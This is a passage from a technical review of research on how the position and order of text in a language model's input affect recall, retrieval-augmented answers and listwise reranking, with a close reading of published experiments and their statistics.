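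Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (*Not All Needles Are Found*, 2026) made the task harder and found that models differ. They hid a paragraph of invented facts in Balzac's novels at ten depths and ten input lengths, up to each model's maximum, which ranged from 128,000 to a million tokens. Some questions asked for a stated fact and others required an inference from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 recalled stated facts almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5-mini averaged 96% but fell to about 80% when the paragraph was halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a clear U-shaped accuracy curve, with inferences near 50% in the middle. However, Haiku averaged only 58.5% on inferences across all depths, so most of its inference errors had causes other than the paragraph's position.

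When the prompt told GPT-5-mini to admit ignorance if the answer was not in the text, its recall of stated facts at full length fell from 89% to 72%. The failures clustered in the middle and later parts of long inputs. An agent with cautious instructions could therefore report that no suitable candidate exists when there is one in the middle of its list.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili also scattered ten facts through the text. GPT-5-mini found all ten when most lay near the edges and none when they clustered in the middle. The reported p-value for this difference is about 0.00001, but the test overstates the evidence because it treats the ten answers in each condition as independent, even though they came from a single arrangement of the text.

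### How full the window is

The results may conflict partly because researchers filled different shares of the context window. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. They put the relevant text first, in the middle or last, and padded the input to fill between 6% and 100% of the window.

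The loss of accuracy in the middle was largest when the input filled no more than half the context window. In fuller inputs, accuracy at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or below it, while accuracy at the end held up, so accuracy rose toward the end instead of following a U shape. Researchers who tested only nearly full windows would find no particular loss in the middle and might wrongly conclude that position no longer mattered.

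Most candidate lists, by contrast, fill very little of the context window. Twenty passages of 100 tokens each fill 0.2% of a million-token window, well below the smallest share that Veseli and colleagues tested. Their results suggest looking for a U-shaped position effect in such a list rather than a slope, but this is an extrapolation from older models.

They also paired each question that required reasoning with one that required only retrieval. For example, given that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, the retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, and the reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. When models got the retrieval question right, they got 72% to 82% of the reasoning questions right, compared with 35% to 52% when retrieval failed. Position also affected reasoning accuracy much less when retrieval succeeded.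 This suggests that a bad position mostly makes a fact harder to find, and that models reason about the fact normally once they have found it. The test doesn't cleanly separate retrieval from reasoning, because all the questions were true-or-false and a lucky guess counts as successful retrieval.

### Harder surroundings

The text around the target can matter as much as the target's position. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, moved the question rather than a document. They put a school-level maths problem at the end or in the middle of inputs of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, and filled the rest with solved maths problems, unanswered maths problems or unrelated prose. Each condition had only 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but many differences were far larger.

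When the filler was solved problems and the input was 64,000 tokens long, MiMo-v2-Flash scored 96% with the relevant text at the end and 8% with it in the middle, while DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode scored 98% in both places. Three of the four newer models in the study also stayed within 4 points. But when the filler was unanswered problems, all four newer models did worse in the middle at every length, by 16 to 56 points. Three of those four had thinking switched on, so reasoning did not prevent the drop. When the filler was unrelated prose, the scores of the five older models that Zhang and colleagues tested changed by at most 4 points at the shortest length.

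Many of the wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems. Among the five older models, this was true of 76% of errors when the target problem was in the middle and 22% when it was at the end. Adding a second copy of the target problem at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal accuracy at 8,000 tokens. The models could evidently solve the problem but had trouble telling which one to solve. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that interference from similar questions may describe this better than position does. A list of 20 similar suppliers is probably more like the maths filler than like prose, so a flat curve for a banjo lesson in a sitcom script may poorly predict position effects in such a list.

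Longer inputs also lower accuracy, apart from any effect of slot. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points across 26 models when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. *ATLAS* (2026), which tested 26 models on inputs of up to a million tokens, also found that performance fell with length, with relatively smaller losses for reasoning models. If an agent misses a good candidate in slot 150 of 200 but finds it in slot 15 of 20, the cause may be the longer list rather than the slot.

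### A closer measurement across architectures

In *Mixing Matters*, Behera, Solanki and Anand avoid the problem with best-minus-worst gaps. They ran each question in the ten-document version of Liu and colleagues' test ten times per model, placing the gold document in each slot once. They measured primacy as accuracy at the start minus accuracy in the middle, and recency as accuracy at the end minus accuracy in the middle. Both differences average zero if slots don't matter. To estimate uncertainty, they resampled questions, keeping each question's ten answers together so that a hard question counted against every slot equally.

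The main comparison was between a Transformer and two versions of Mamba, a state-space model. All three had about 2.8 billion parameters and the same training text. The results for 800 questions, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals for the two effects, were:

| Model | Primacy | Recency | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (Pythia) | 5.2 (3.2 to 7.2) | 7.5 (5.4 to 9.7) | 9.1 | 64.0 |
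| Mamba | −0.1 (−1.6 to 1.4) | 7.7 (5.8 to 9.7) | 11.5 | 61.5 |
| Mamba-2 | −1.8 (−3.4 to −0.3) | 10.5 (8.6 to 12.4) | 12.8 | 61.9 |

All three models favoured the end, but only the Transformer favoured the beginning. Their ceilings are similar, so the contrast doesn't simply reflect one model being better at answering questions. The contrast disappeared among smaller models, but the smallest Transformer answered only 0.9% of the questions even when given only the gold document, and a model that can hardly answer any questions has an almost flat position curve whatever its architecture.

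In a preliminary run with 200 questions, moving the gold document from the middle to the first slot raised the Transformer's accuracy by 11.5 points. With a sham gold document, which doesn't supply the answer and so should have no effect, the primacy effect was 0.5 points (−3.3 to 4.3). The procedure itself is therefore unlikely to have produced the 11.5 points, although the interval is wide enough to include a small artefact. Reordering the distractors changed accuracy by up to 2.3 points, which is about the size of the English gaps that Li and colleagues found in large models, but the comparison is rough because it involves a different model and fewer questions.

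Pythia and Mamba differ in more than how they combine tokens, so Behera and colleagues also compared two models with 8 billion parameters that share their training data and most of their design. One was a pure state-space model, and the other added some attention layers, the component that lets a Transformer look back. Primacy was 0.8 points in the pure model and 2.7 in the hybrid, and only the second figure was clearly above zero. This comparison doesn't show whether attention causes primacy, because the difference between the two models was 1.9 points, with an interval from −0.6 to 4.4.

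Changing the prompt had effects as large as the differences between architectures. A new template nearly erased a Transformer's primacy effect, and repeating the question after the documents created one in a state-space model. When the question came only before the documents, the state-space model's recency effect fell from 7.0 points to 1.0. Some of the recency effect may therefore come from a document's closeness to the question rather than its position at the end of the list. These tests used 100 to 200 questions and changed several features of the prompt at once, so they can't confirm this explanation.

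*Mixing Matters* tests small models, most of them several years old, and describes all its results as exploratory. It sets aside 1,855 of the 2,655 questions for a confirmatory test that has not yet been run.

### Proposed causes

The contrast between Transformers and state-space models fits a theory about causal masking, the rule that each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Suppose each of three tokens divides its attention equally among the tokens it can see. After one layer, the third token's content comes equally from all three. But the second token now contains some of the first, so the first token's share of the third token's content rises to 61% after two layers and 79% after three. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that in a network made only of such layers, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number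 of layers grows.

Real Transformers don't collapse in this way because they also have residual connections, which carry each token's content forward past every layer and so favour the most recent tokens. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derives a U-shaped curve of influence from masking and residual connections alone, and finds the same curve in a 24-layer network with random weights, so the curve is present before any training. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to trained models. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, their predictions were about 85% closer to the measured influence of each token than those of the theory without residual connections.

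Positional encoding, which gives a model each token's position, is another possible cause. Many encodings weaken attention to distant tokens. Wu and colleagues and Herasimchyk and colleagues both show that this counteracts the bias towards the beginning that masking creates. Chowdhury found that a common encoding made no difference in the untrained network, but this doesn't contradict their results, because a model can learn to rely on the encoding during training.

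The mathematics is sound, but it describes how strongly a token influences the model's final state, which Chowdhury says is not a measure of retrieval accuracy. The advantage he finds for the end of the input is a spike at the last token, which in most prompts belongs to the question or the instructions rather than to the last document. DeepSeek-V3.2, also a causal Transformer, recalled Balzac facts almost perfectly at every depth, so architecture may create a tendency that training can largely overcome.

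Evidence is mixed on whether attention to the first token explains primacy. Many Transformers direct a large share of their attention to that token even when it means nothing, a pattern called an attention sink. When Salvatore and colleagues disabled the layers with the strongest sinks in their small models, primacy disappeared, but recall also fell across the rest of the list. In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) trained four models of about a million parameters each and found that sink strength and position bias changed independently. Larger models may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to treat the two as the same thing.

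Training can change the curve. The models of Salvatore and colleagues showed primacy, recency or both, depending on their training task. *Mixing Matters* found no detectable change in shape between state-space models trained on two general text collections. *LongCrafter* (2026) trained models on questions built to require evidence from across long inputs, and accuracy then depended less on which of 20 slots held the gold document. The kind of retrieval that training examples require may matter more than the choice of general text collection, though no experiment here compares the two directly in one model.

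### Finding the answer and choosing a candidate

Placement experiments have only one right answer, whether it is a passage or a tool in a catalogue. A model that is equally accurate wherever that answer appears may therefore still strongly favour early slots when several candidates are acceptable.

Suppose that five of the 20 documents contained the answer instead of one. A model that read every document perfectly but always relied on the first suitable one would score 100% in every arrangement. Its position curve would be flat, and its accuracy would not show that it ignored the other four. This hardly matters to someone who only wants the answer, but if the five documents were offers from equally good suppliers, the supplier listed first would get every order.

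A model whose accuracy dips in the middle often fails to use a document in slot 10 even when only that document contains the answer, so it is unlikely to judge a supplier in slot 10 fairly. A flat accuracy curve removes that worry, but it doesn't show how the model chooses between two suppliers when it has read both descriptions and either would be acceptable.

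## Shuffling the passages a retriever returns

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a common way to have a language model answer from documents instead of memory. A search program called a retriever scores the passages in a collection against the question and returns the few that score highest. Another program pastes them into the prompt, usually in order from highest score to lowest, and the model uses them to write its answer.

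A retriever's list differs from the lists in placement experiments, where exactly one document contains the answer. A retriever may return several passages with the answer, or none. It ranks passages high when they resemble the question, and a wrong passage that resembles the question is also more likely to mislead the model. Passages with the answer and misleading ones therefore both collect near the top, so moving a single gold document through a list of harmless ones doesn't show how order affects a real list.

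### Measuring how much a passage misleads

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a score for misleading passages. They show a model a question and one passage that lacks the answer, with instructions to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage doesn't answer the question. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

A passage's score is the probability that the model answers the question even though the passage doesn't contain the answer. For example, the question might ask when Abraham Lincoln was born, and the passage might give the birth date of his son Robert. If the model has a 10% chance of declining to answer, the passage scores 0.9.

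Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages nearer the top of the search results had higher distraction scores. Adding a reranker, a second model that re-sorts the first results, raised the scores at the top further. An irrelevant passage that gets past both the retriever and the reranker also tends to mislead the model writing the answer.

In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) applied the score to a keyword retriever and a meaning-based retriever, each with and without a reranker. They counted a passage as a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8. With the keyword retriever, 51% of questions had at least one hard distractor in the top ten passages, rising to 60% with reranking. With the meaning-based retriever, the share was 63% without reranking and 66% with it.

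A fixed threshold is slightly risky because a model can answer from memory, which raises the score whatever the passage contains, but memory is unlikely to explain most of these cases. The model scored, Qwen 2.5 7B, could answer 69% of the TriviaQA questions without any passages but only 20% of those in PopQA, a set about obscure subjects. With the best retriever, hard distractors turned up for 45% of the TriviaQA questions and 76% of the PopQA ones, whereas memory would have produced more of them on TriviaQA.

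### Good slots also help bad passages

Cuconasu and colleagues first tested placement with lists of five passages. When they moved a relevant passage among weak distractors (those scoring below 0.2), Qwen's accuracy was 80.8% with that passage in slot 1, about 79% in slots 2 and 3, 79.9% in slot 4 and 82.7% in slot 5. They then moved a hard distractor among weak ones. Qwen's chance of answering when it should have declined was 36% to 44% with the hard distractor near either end, and 28% to 34% with it in the middle. Hard distractors therefore did the most harm near the ends of the list, where Qwen also made the best use of relevant passages.

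A hard distractor lowered accuracy by 6.1 points in slot 3 and by 7.4 points in slot 5, averaged over placements of the relevant passage in slots 1, 2 and 4. Most of the drop came from including the distractor at all. Moving it from slot 3 to slot 5 lowered accuracy by only about one more point.

### Five arrangements of the same results

For the realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues took 1,500 new questions and gave the models whatever the retriever returned, in five arrangements:

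- Retriever's order, with the top result first.
- Reversed order, with the top result last and so closest to the question.
- Random order.
- Maximum relevance, with the top results in the slots where a relevant passage had helped most. For Qwen with five passages, the best result went in slot 5, the next in slot 1, and then slots 4, 3 and 2.
- Minimum distraction, with the top results in the slots where a hard distractor had done least harm.

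The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the top five passages from the strongest retrieval set-up.

| Model | Retriever's order | Reversed | Random | Maximum relevance | Minimum distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

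Only one arrangement did significantly better than random order, and only in one setting. When Qwen read ten passages from the meaning-based retriever without reranking, maximum relevance scored 71.0% and random order 68.9%. Across all models, retrievers and list lengths, there are 56 possible comparisons with random order, so about three would pass a 5% test by chance even if order had no effect.

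The measured benefit of a reordering scheme depends heavily on the baseline. Maximum relevance improved Qwen's accuracy by 3.2 points over the retriever's order, but by 0.7 points over random order. A developer who tested the scheme only against the retriever's order could credit it with the full 3.2 points, although a random shuffle would have produced 2.5 of them.

These results may still reflect a small real effect. Reversed order beat the retriever's order in 12 of the 14 combinations of model, retriever and list length, by an average of one point. The combinations share the same questions and more than half use the same model, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 independent experiments. But they do suggest that putting the best passage next to the question is a reasonable default for these models.

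### Do the effects cancel?

Cuconasu and colleagues explain the small differences by cancellation. Relevant passages and hard distractors both rank high, so moving the top results into favoured positions promotes both, and the harm from the distractors offsets the benefit from the relevant passages. Moving the top results into neglected positions hides both kinds of passage.

Cancellation probably happens to some extent, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, and the result would be unsurprising without it. In the placement test, Qwen's accuracy averaged 80.3% over the five slots and reached 82.7% in the best one. Even a scheme that always put the relevant passage in the best slot, in a list without hard distractors, would therefore have gained only 2.4 points over random order. A real retriever often misidentifies the relevant passage, which shrinks the gain further. Order also matters little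 when the model can answer without the passages, and Llama 3.3 70B got 92% of the TriviaQA questions right with none. A direct test of cancellation would remove the hard distractors from real lists and check whether the arrangements then differ in accuracy.

Other models show much stronger position effects, and not all in the same direction. In *Lost but Not Only in the Middle*, Hutter, Rau and colleagues (2025) tested four older open models by moving one document with the answer through lists of five or ten. All four showed a significant position effect when the distractors were passages that a keyword search had returned for the question, but the three larger models showed no significant effect when the distractors were chosen at random. With the keyword-search distractors, moving the document from first to last in a list of five lowered Llama 2 7B's score by 12.5% and raised Mixtral's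 by 6.8%. With random distractors, the same move changed either score by less than 2%. On another set of questions, Llama 2 did best with the document in the middle.

Strong distractors thus enlarged the slot effect here rather than cancelling it, because Hutter and colleagues moved only the document with the answer. Whenever it left a favoured slot, a strong distractor took its place. The schemes that Cuconasu and colleagues tested move good and bad passages together. Hutter and colleagues' results also mean that an arrangement tuned for Llama 2 would probably harm Mixtral's performance.

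Reordering passages can fail to help even when a model strongly prefers one slot. In *Lost at the End*, three models that read images and text scored 16 to 26 points higher with the gold passage first than with it last, among distractors from a real retriever. But on 254 questions for which the retriever had already placed a gold passage in the top ten, moving that passage to slot 1 raised accuracy only from 47.6% to 50.8%, which could be noise. Moving it to slot 10 lowered accuracy to 42.1%. The gain was probably small because the retriever had usually put the passage near the top already. For a model like this, random order could well be worse than the retriever's order.

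Order can matter even when a second relevant passage is included. On 240 questions with two passages containing the answer, accuracy was 50.8% when only one was included, in slot 1, and 41.7% when both were included, in slots 5 and 10.

Cuconasu and colleagues' result is therefore narrower than the question in their title. It covers lists of five or ten passages, factual questions in English and four open models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models received the text of every passage, so the finding does not cover agents that choose which results to open.

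### Stable averages, unstable answers

In most other experiments with short lists, order has little effect on overall accuracy. In *Return or Revise?* (2026), a fine-tuned model reads five retrieved passages and decides whether to keep a draft answer or replace it with a revised one. Reversing or shuffling the passages changed accuracy by at most 0.18 points, while training runs that differed only in random seed were up to 0.43 points apart. Order had less chance to affect accuracy here because the model only chooses between two existing answers and the researchers retrained it for each kind of order.

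Fine-tuned models can be more sensitive to passage order. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the retriever's order with a random one for seven versions of Llama 3 8B, most of them fine-tuned, on three sets of questions. Shuffling lowered accuracy in all 21 comparisons, by 0.3 to 5.7 points. The two largest drops were in the model given ordinary fine-tuning on questions with retrieved passages, perhaps because it had learned to rely on the best passage being in a certain place. *ReFilter* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also found that standard RAG lost accuracy when the passages were shuffled, and lost more than the paper's own method, which filters the passages before combining them with the model's internal state.

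A steady average can also hide many changed answers, as it did for one small model in Ku's exam tests. Another test in *Stable-RAG* kept the gold document in one slot and reordered the other four passages. With an ordinary Llama 3 8B, the reordering produced wrong answers on 50.8% of 1,000 questions when the gold document was in slot 1, and on 85.5% when it was in slot 4. These figures don't measure how often a single shuffle changes an answer, because the model would probably have missed some questions in any order, and because trying many orders turns up failures that one shuffle would miss. They still give reason not to infer from a stable accuracy score that any particular answer is stable.

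### When the order is part of the content

Passage order can carry useful information as well as introduce effects that a good experiment averages out. For example, to name another book by the author of *The Good Earth*, a model has to learn from one passage that Pearl S. Buck wrote it and from another what else she wrote. Researchers call questions like this multi-hop, and their passages have a natural reading order.

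Fazili, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *GenSco*, built a system that splits such a question into steps, picks a passage for each step and presents the passages in that order. On 250 questions, shuffling the passages cut GPT-3.5's share of exactly correct answers from 44.4% to 38.0% in one version of the system and from 41.6% to 38.4% in the other, which are drops of 16 and 8 questions. The researchers give no significance test, and the smaller drop in particular could easily be chance.

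Yu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing Multi-Hop Reasoning Potential in Large Language Models*, removed all the distractors and tried every order of the two, three or four passages that a question needs. In four models, the best and worst orders differed by 10 to 26 points on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. This gap overstates the benefit of a sensible order, because Yu and colleagues chose the best order for each question by how probable it made the correct answer. Noise alone would produce some gap. The gap also grew with the number of passages, but four passages have 24 possible orders and two have only 2, so the best and worst were picked from a larger set.

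Huang, Vougiouklis and colleagues (2025), in *Masking in Multi-hop QA*, ran a fairer test by fixing the order in advance. For 2,417 questions, they placed the needed passages among distractors, either in the order of the reasoning or in reverse. Before fine-tuning, neither order was consistently better for the eight Qwen and Llama models they tested. After fine-tuning on similar questions, all eight did better with the reasoning order, by 2.7 to 8.1 points, even though the training examples had followed no such order.

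Huang and colleagues suspected that the advantage of the reasoning order came from causal masking, under which the model can use the passage about *The Good Earth* to interpret the passage about Buck's books only if the *Good Earth* passage comes first. When they let the models attend to both earlier and later text within the input and fine-tuned them again, the advantage shrank in all eight models, to between −0.2 and 3.4 points. This supports their explanation. It also indicates that a good order is worth a few points for most of these models, well below what Yu and colleagues' extremes suggest.

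A fall in accuracy after shuffling is ambiguous for such questions, because the shuffle may have moved the needed passages to worse slots or broken up their sequence. An experimenter can test the effect of slot by moving the passages through the list as a block, which keeps their order, and the effect of order by reversing them within the same slots.

### Which source the model seems to trust

Shuffling matters most for claims about which sources a model relies on. One test in *Lost at the End* placed the gold passage last, after nine distractors in the retriever's order. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B took a wrong answer from a distractor, it used the top-ranked one 56% of the time. That distractor also came first in the context, so the result doesn't show whether the model favored it for its relevance or its position.

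The researchers separated the two explanations by reversing the order of the distractors. The model then took its wrong answer 73 times from the lowest-ranked distractor, now first, and only 7 times from the top-ranked one, now ninth. Averaged over reversed and shuffled lists, about 43% of these wrong answers came from the distractor in slot 1, and 11% came from the top-ranked distractor, the rate expected by chance with nine distractors. The model's apparent preference for the most relevant distractor was entirely an effect of its slot.

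Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, studied questions whose passages disagree or describe different things, where a good answer should cover all of them. For example, one question asks what Peter Cusack is known for, and its passages describe a musician and a rugby league player with that name. To estimate each passage's share in an answer, they used a small separate model to calculate how much the answer's probability rose when the passage was added to different subsets of the others. The first passage had an outsized share in the answers of all seven models they tested, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

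They then shuffled the passages for two of the models. With Llama 3.1 8B, the first passage's share fell from 69% to 59% for shared names and from 38% to 35% for passages with different levels of detail, but rose from 35% to 47% for opposing viewpoints. Equal treatment would give the first passage roughly a third in the first case and a fifth in the others. GPT-OSS-20B also favoured the first passage after shuffling. The exact shares are uncertain because the small scoring model may itself favour certain positions, and replacing it changed how uneven the shares looked.

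Yang and colleagues call this pattern "implicit trust allocation" and treat the shuffle as a remedy that failed. But shuffling only changes which passage gets the advantage of coming first. If the first passage keeps its large share whatever it contains, that share doesn't reflect trust in a particular source.

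## Changing the input order of language-model rankers

Search systems often use a retriever to pick perhaps 100 candidate passages and a reranker to put them in a better order. The retriever is often BM25, a fast formula that scores passages by the query words they contain. A listwise reranker is a language model that reads many candidates together and either writes out their numbers from best to worst, as in [4] > [2] > [1], or gives each one a score that a program sorts. A pointwise reranker scores each passage in a separate prompt, so a passage's position among the candidates cannot affect its score.

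A language-model ranker outputs an ordering, so the order of its input can carry over directly into its output. When a model instead answers a question from retrieved passages, their order affects the answer only indirectly.

### How nDCG@10 rewards copying

The usual measure of a ranking is nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten ranks. A relevant passage at rank r adds its relevance grade divided by log2(1 + r) to the total. A passage with a grade of 1 therefore contributes 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2, 0.50 at rank 3 and 0.43 at rank 4. Passages below rank 10 contribute nothing. Dividing the total by the highest possible total gives a score between 0 and 1, which many papers multiply by 100 and report in points.

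Suppose a retriever returns four passages, of which the first and third are relevant. Their discounted gain is 1 + 0.50 = 1.50. The best possible order would give 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the retriever's nDCG is 0.92. A ranker that returns the list unread and unchanged also scores 0.92. If the input list is reversed, the relevant passages are in slots 2 and 4, and the same ranker scores 0.65. Its average over all possible input orders is 0.79. A ranker that judges relevance perfectly scores 1 whatever the input order.

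Real rankers may copy the input order only in part, for instance by adding a small bonus for early positions to their own estimates of relevance. This bonus tends to help when the retriever has sorted the list, because the retriever's order contains information about relevance. The higher score is a fair measure of the whole search system, but it is partly due to the retriever.

A researcher can check for this with three extra results:

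- The score of the input returned unchanged shows what the ranker started from.
- A shuffled input removes the information in the order.
- A reversed input makes the order misleading, so a ranker that leans on early slots should lose more than it does from a shuffle. In the example it loses about twice as much.

### Scores that need no judgement

Scoring the unchanged input order is the easiest of these checks, and it can change how good a ranker's score looks. *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (2025) reports that Llama 3.2 1B, prompted to rank passages, scored 67.5 on SciFact, a collection of scientific claims. That is not far below the 70.4 of GPT-3.5 with a similar method. But *ResRank* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 67.9 for the unchanged BM25 order. Llama scored below BM25 on all ten collections that appear in both papers, by 0.2 to 7.0 points. We can't tell from these scores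 whether Llama copied its input or ranked badly by itself, but they provide no evidence of skill.

The program around the model can also copy the input order. In *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions* (Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 graded passages for relevance and gave both passages the same grade in nearly half of all pairs, so a separate rule had to order the tied passages. The rankings averaged 46.8 points over 18 collections when that rule ignored the input order and 51.1 when it kept tied passages in their input order. The model's grades were the same either way, so the extra 4.3 points came entirely from the retriever's ordering.

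When a model's answer is unreadable, the initial ranking can also affect the results. *More Efficient LLM Reranking with Whole-Pool, Setwise, Long-Context Language Models* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) falls back on the BM25 ranking when an answer still can't be parsed after three retries. This happened only about once in 15 queries with the paper's main method, so it hardly affects those results. A weaker model that often breaks the output format could gain much more from this rule.

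### Reversing the input to ResRank

ResRank compresses each passage into a single vector, and a language model scores 100 of these vectors in one pass. Ke and colleagues tested it on eight collections from BEIR, a set of search benchmarks on varied subjects, with the BM25 results in three orders. The table shows nDCG@10 in points for the average and for four of the collections.

| Ranking | Average of eight | TREC-COVID | News | Signal | Touché |
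|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 order, unchanged | 43.8 | 59.5 | 39.5 | 33.1 | 44.2 |
| ResRank, BM25 order | 54.4 | 84.1 | 54.9 | 35.3 | 39.5 |
| ResRank, random order | 51.6 | 87.0 | 54.6 | 27.7 | 34.2 |
| ResRank, reversed order | 48.2 | 82.6 | 51.3 | 23.2 | 26.5 |

Reversing the input lowered scores by 6.2 points on average, and shuffling it lowered them by 2.8, close to the two-to-one ratio in the four-passage example. ResRank's output still clearly reflects relevance, since a ranker that returned the 100 passages in shuffled order would do far worse than BM25. But shuffling reduced ResRank's average gain over BM25 from 10.6 points to 7.8, so about a quarter of the apparent gain depended on receiving a sorted list.

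The effect of shuffling varied widely around the average from one collection to another. Ke and colleagues report that ResRank scored highest of the systems they compared on both News and Signal. Shuffling barely changed its score on News, but on Signal the shuffled score was 5.4 points below plain BM25, so its first place there depended on the input order. On TREC-COVID, the score improved with shuffling, although the collection has only 50 queries and the paper gives one figure per order without a margin of error.

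Ke and colleagues attribute the effect to causal masking, but a learned preference for early slots could produce the same scores. *InsertRank* (2025) offers a more informative comparison because it restores the retriever's information in another form. On BRIGHT, a benchmark whose queries require reasoning, shuffling the passages lowered the average score from 33.4 to 28.5. Printing each passage's BM25 score beside its text, with the passages still shuffled, raised the average to 32.2. This suggests that shuffling hurt mainly by removing the retriever's ranking information, which the model could use almost as well in numerical form. That explanation doesn't fit the results on R2MED, a medical benchmark, where shuffling raised the score from 48.0 to 48.8 and adding the BM25 scores then lowered it to 44.5.

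Hang Li and colleagues found losses with ordinary instruction-tuned models too. Their method repeatedly shows a model all the remaining candidates and asks for the best and the worst. Shuffling or reversing the 100 candidates for each of 43 web queries lowered nDCG@10 for all three models they tested. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for Llama 3.1 8B with reversed input. For comparison, that model beat BM25 by 11.6 points in the main experiment, which added a second set of queries. Replacing the consecutive passage numbers with numbers unrelated to position had only small and inconsistent effects, so a preference for low numbers is unlikely to explain the losses.

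### Shuffling the input to QRRanker

QRRanker at first looks much more robust to input order. In *Query-focused and Memory-aware Reranker for Long Context Processing*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained QRRanker to rank passages by how much attention certain components of the model give each passage when processing the question. They tested it on 50 candidates, both in the retriever's order and shuffled, and measured recall@3, the percentage of the needed passages that reach the top three.

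| Ranking | HotpotQA | LoCoMo |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever's order, unchanged | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| Shuffled order, unchanged | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| QRRanker, retriever's order | 95.1 | 87.3 |
| QRRanker, shuffled order | 91.7 | 85.4 |

HotpotQA questions need two passages, and LoCoMo questions are about long conversations. Even with shuffled input, QRRanker did far better than the retriever, so most of its success comes from the content of the passages.

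The reported results do not show that QRRanker is less sensitive to order than ResRank. The 6-point loss usually associated with ResRank comes from reversal, which Yuqing Li and colleagues did not test. Shuffling removed 28% of QRRanker's gain over the retriever on HotpotQA and 18% on LoCoMo, compared with 26% of ResRank's gain on BEIR. The measures also differ. A passage that slips from rank 1 to rank 3 loses half its credit under nDCG@10 and none under recall@3. QRRanker also had half as many candidates and a stronger retriever, which left less room for error. A fair comparison would run both rankers on the same lists, in the same orders, with the same measure.

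The individual rankings were less steady than the recall figures. Yuqing Li and colleagues shuffled the LoCoMo lists five times and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau averaged 0.64, so about 18% of pairs switched order from one shuffle to another. Many of these switches may involve irrelevant passages near the bottom of the rankings, where they do little harm.

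### A slot effect that is not copying

In *Ranked by Position*, Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B to rank 25 films for a user from the user's viewing history. They then moved one film from each list through all 25 slots, while the other films stayed the same, and recorded where the model ranked it. The results differed from the pattern expected of a ranker that copies its input, which should favour the first slot.

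They moved films in which the user had no recorded interest. Averaged over the test lists, such a film's output rank differed by 3.09 places between its best and worst input slots. The best slots were a little before the middle of the list, and the first slot and the last ones were worse. For a second model, trained the same way but modified so that it can't use the candidates' order, the difference was 0.06 places, so the procedure itself adds almost nothing to the measured effect.

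The order-sensitive Llama ranked films better than the order-blind version, scoring 82.9 on nDCG@10 compared with 78.4. Copying the input order can't explain the higher score, because Zhang and colleagues put the films that the user later rated in random positions. A model can evidently judge relevance better and still move an unwanted film by three places just because the input order changed.

A test that reverses the input could easily miss an effect like this one, because a model that disfavours both ends of the input would penalise the top retrieved film about equally in either order. The score might hardly change.

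### Equal scores, different lists

A ranker can return different passages after shuffling even when its nDCG@10 is unchanged. Frohmann and colleagues trained five versions of a scorer based on Qwen3-4B, and the versions' average nDCG@10 differed by at most one point. They set a minimum score for keeping a passage, as a program might before sending results to a reviewer, and rescored every list in ten random orders. To compare two kept sets, they divided the number of passages in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 0.66 for the least stable version and 0.84 for the most stable.

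The program split the 100 passages into batches of 20, so each shuffle changed which passages shared a prompt, and part of this instability is therefore not a slot effect. Results were also unstable for shorter lists of candidate answers. For 65.4% of queries, the untrained model's top choice was right for some of ten random orders and wrong for others.

Published rankers vary widely in how much their output depends on input order. When the same passages were given in two random orders, jina-reranker-v3 reversed the relative ranking of 16% of all passage pairs and RankZephyr reversed 40%. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on 50%. Yet the two rankers had similar nDCG@10 scores on the 2019 web-search queries, 72 for jina-reranker-v3 and 74 for RankZephyr. nDCG@10 ignores everything below rank 10, and RankZephyr processes the list in overlapping windows, which may leave many weaker passages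 close to where they started.

### Can two orders predict the next four?

If rankings change with input order, a developer might run each query in two orders and spend more computation on the queries where the results disagree, for example by averaging over many orders. This makes sense only if disagreement between two orders predicts disagreement among untried orders. Du (2026) tested that assumption in *When Does Permutation Instability Generalize?*

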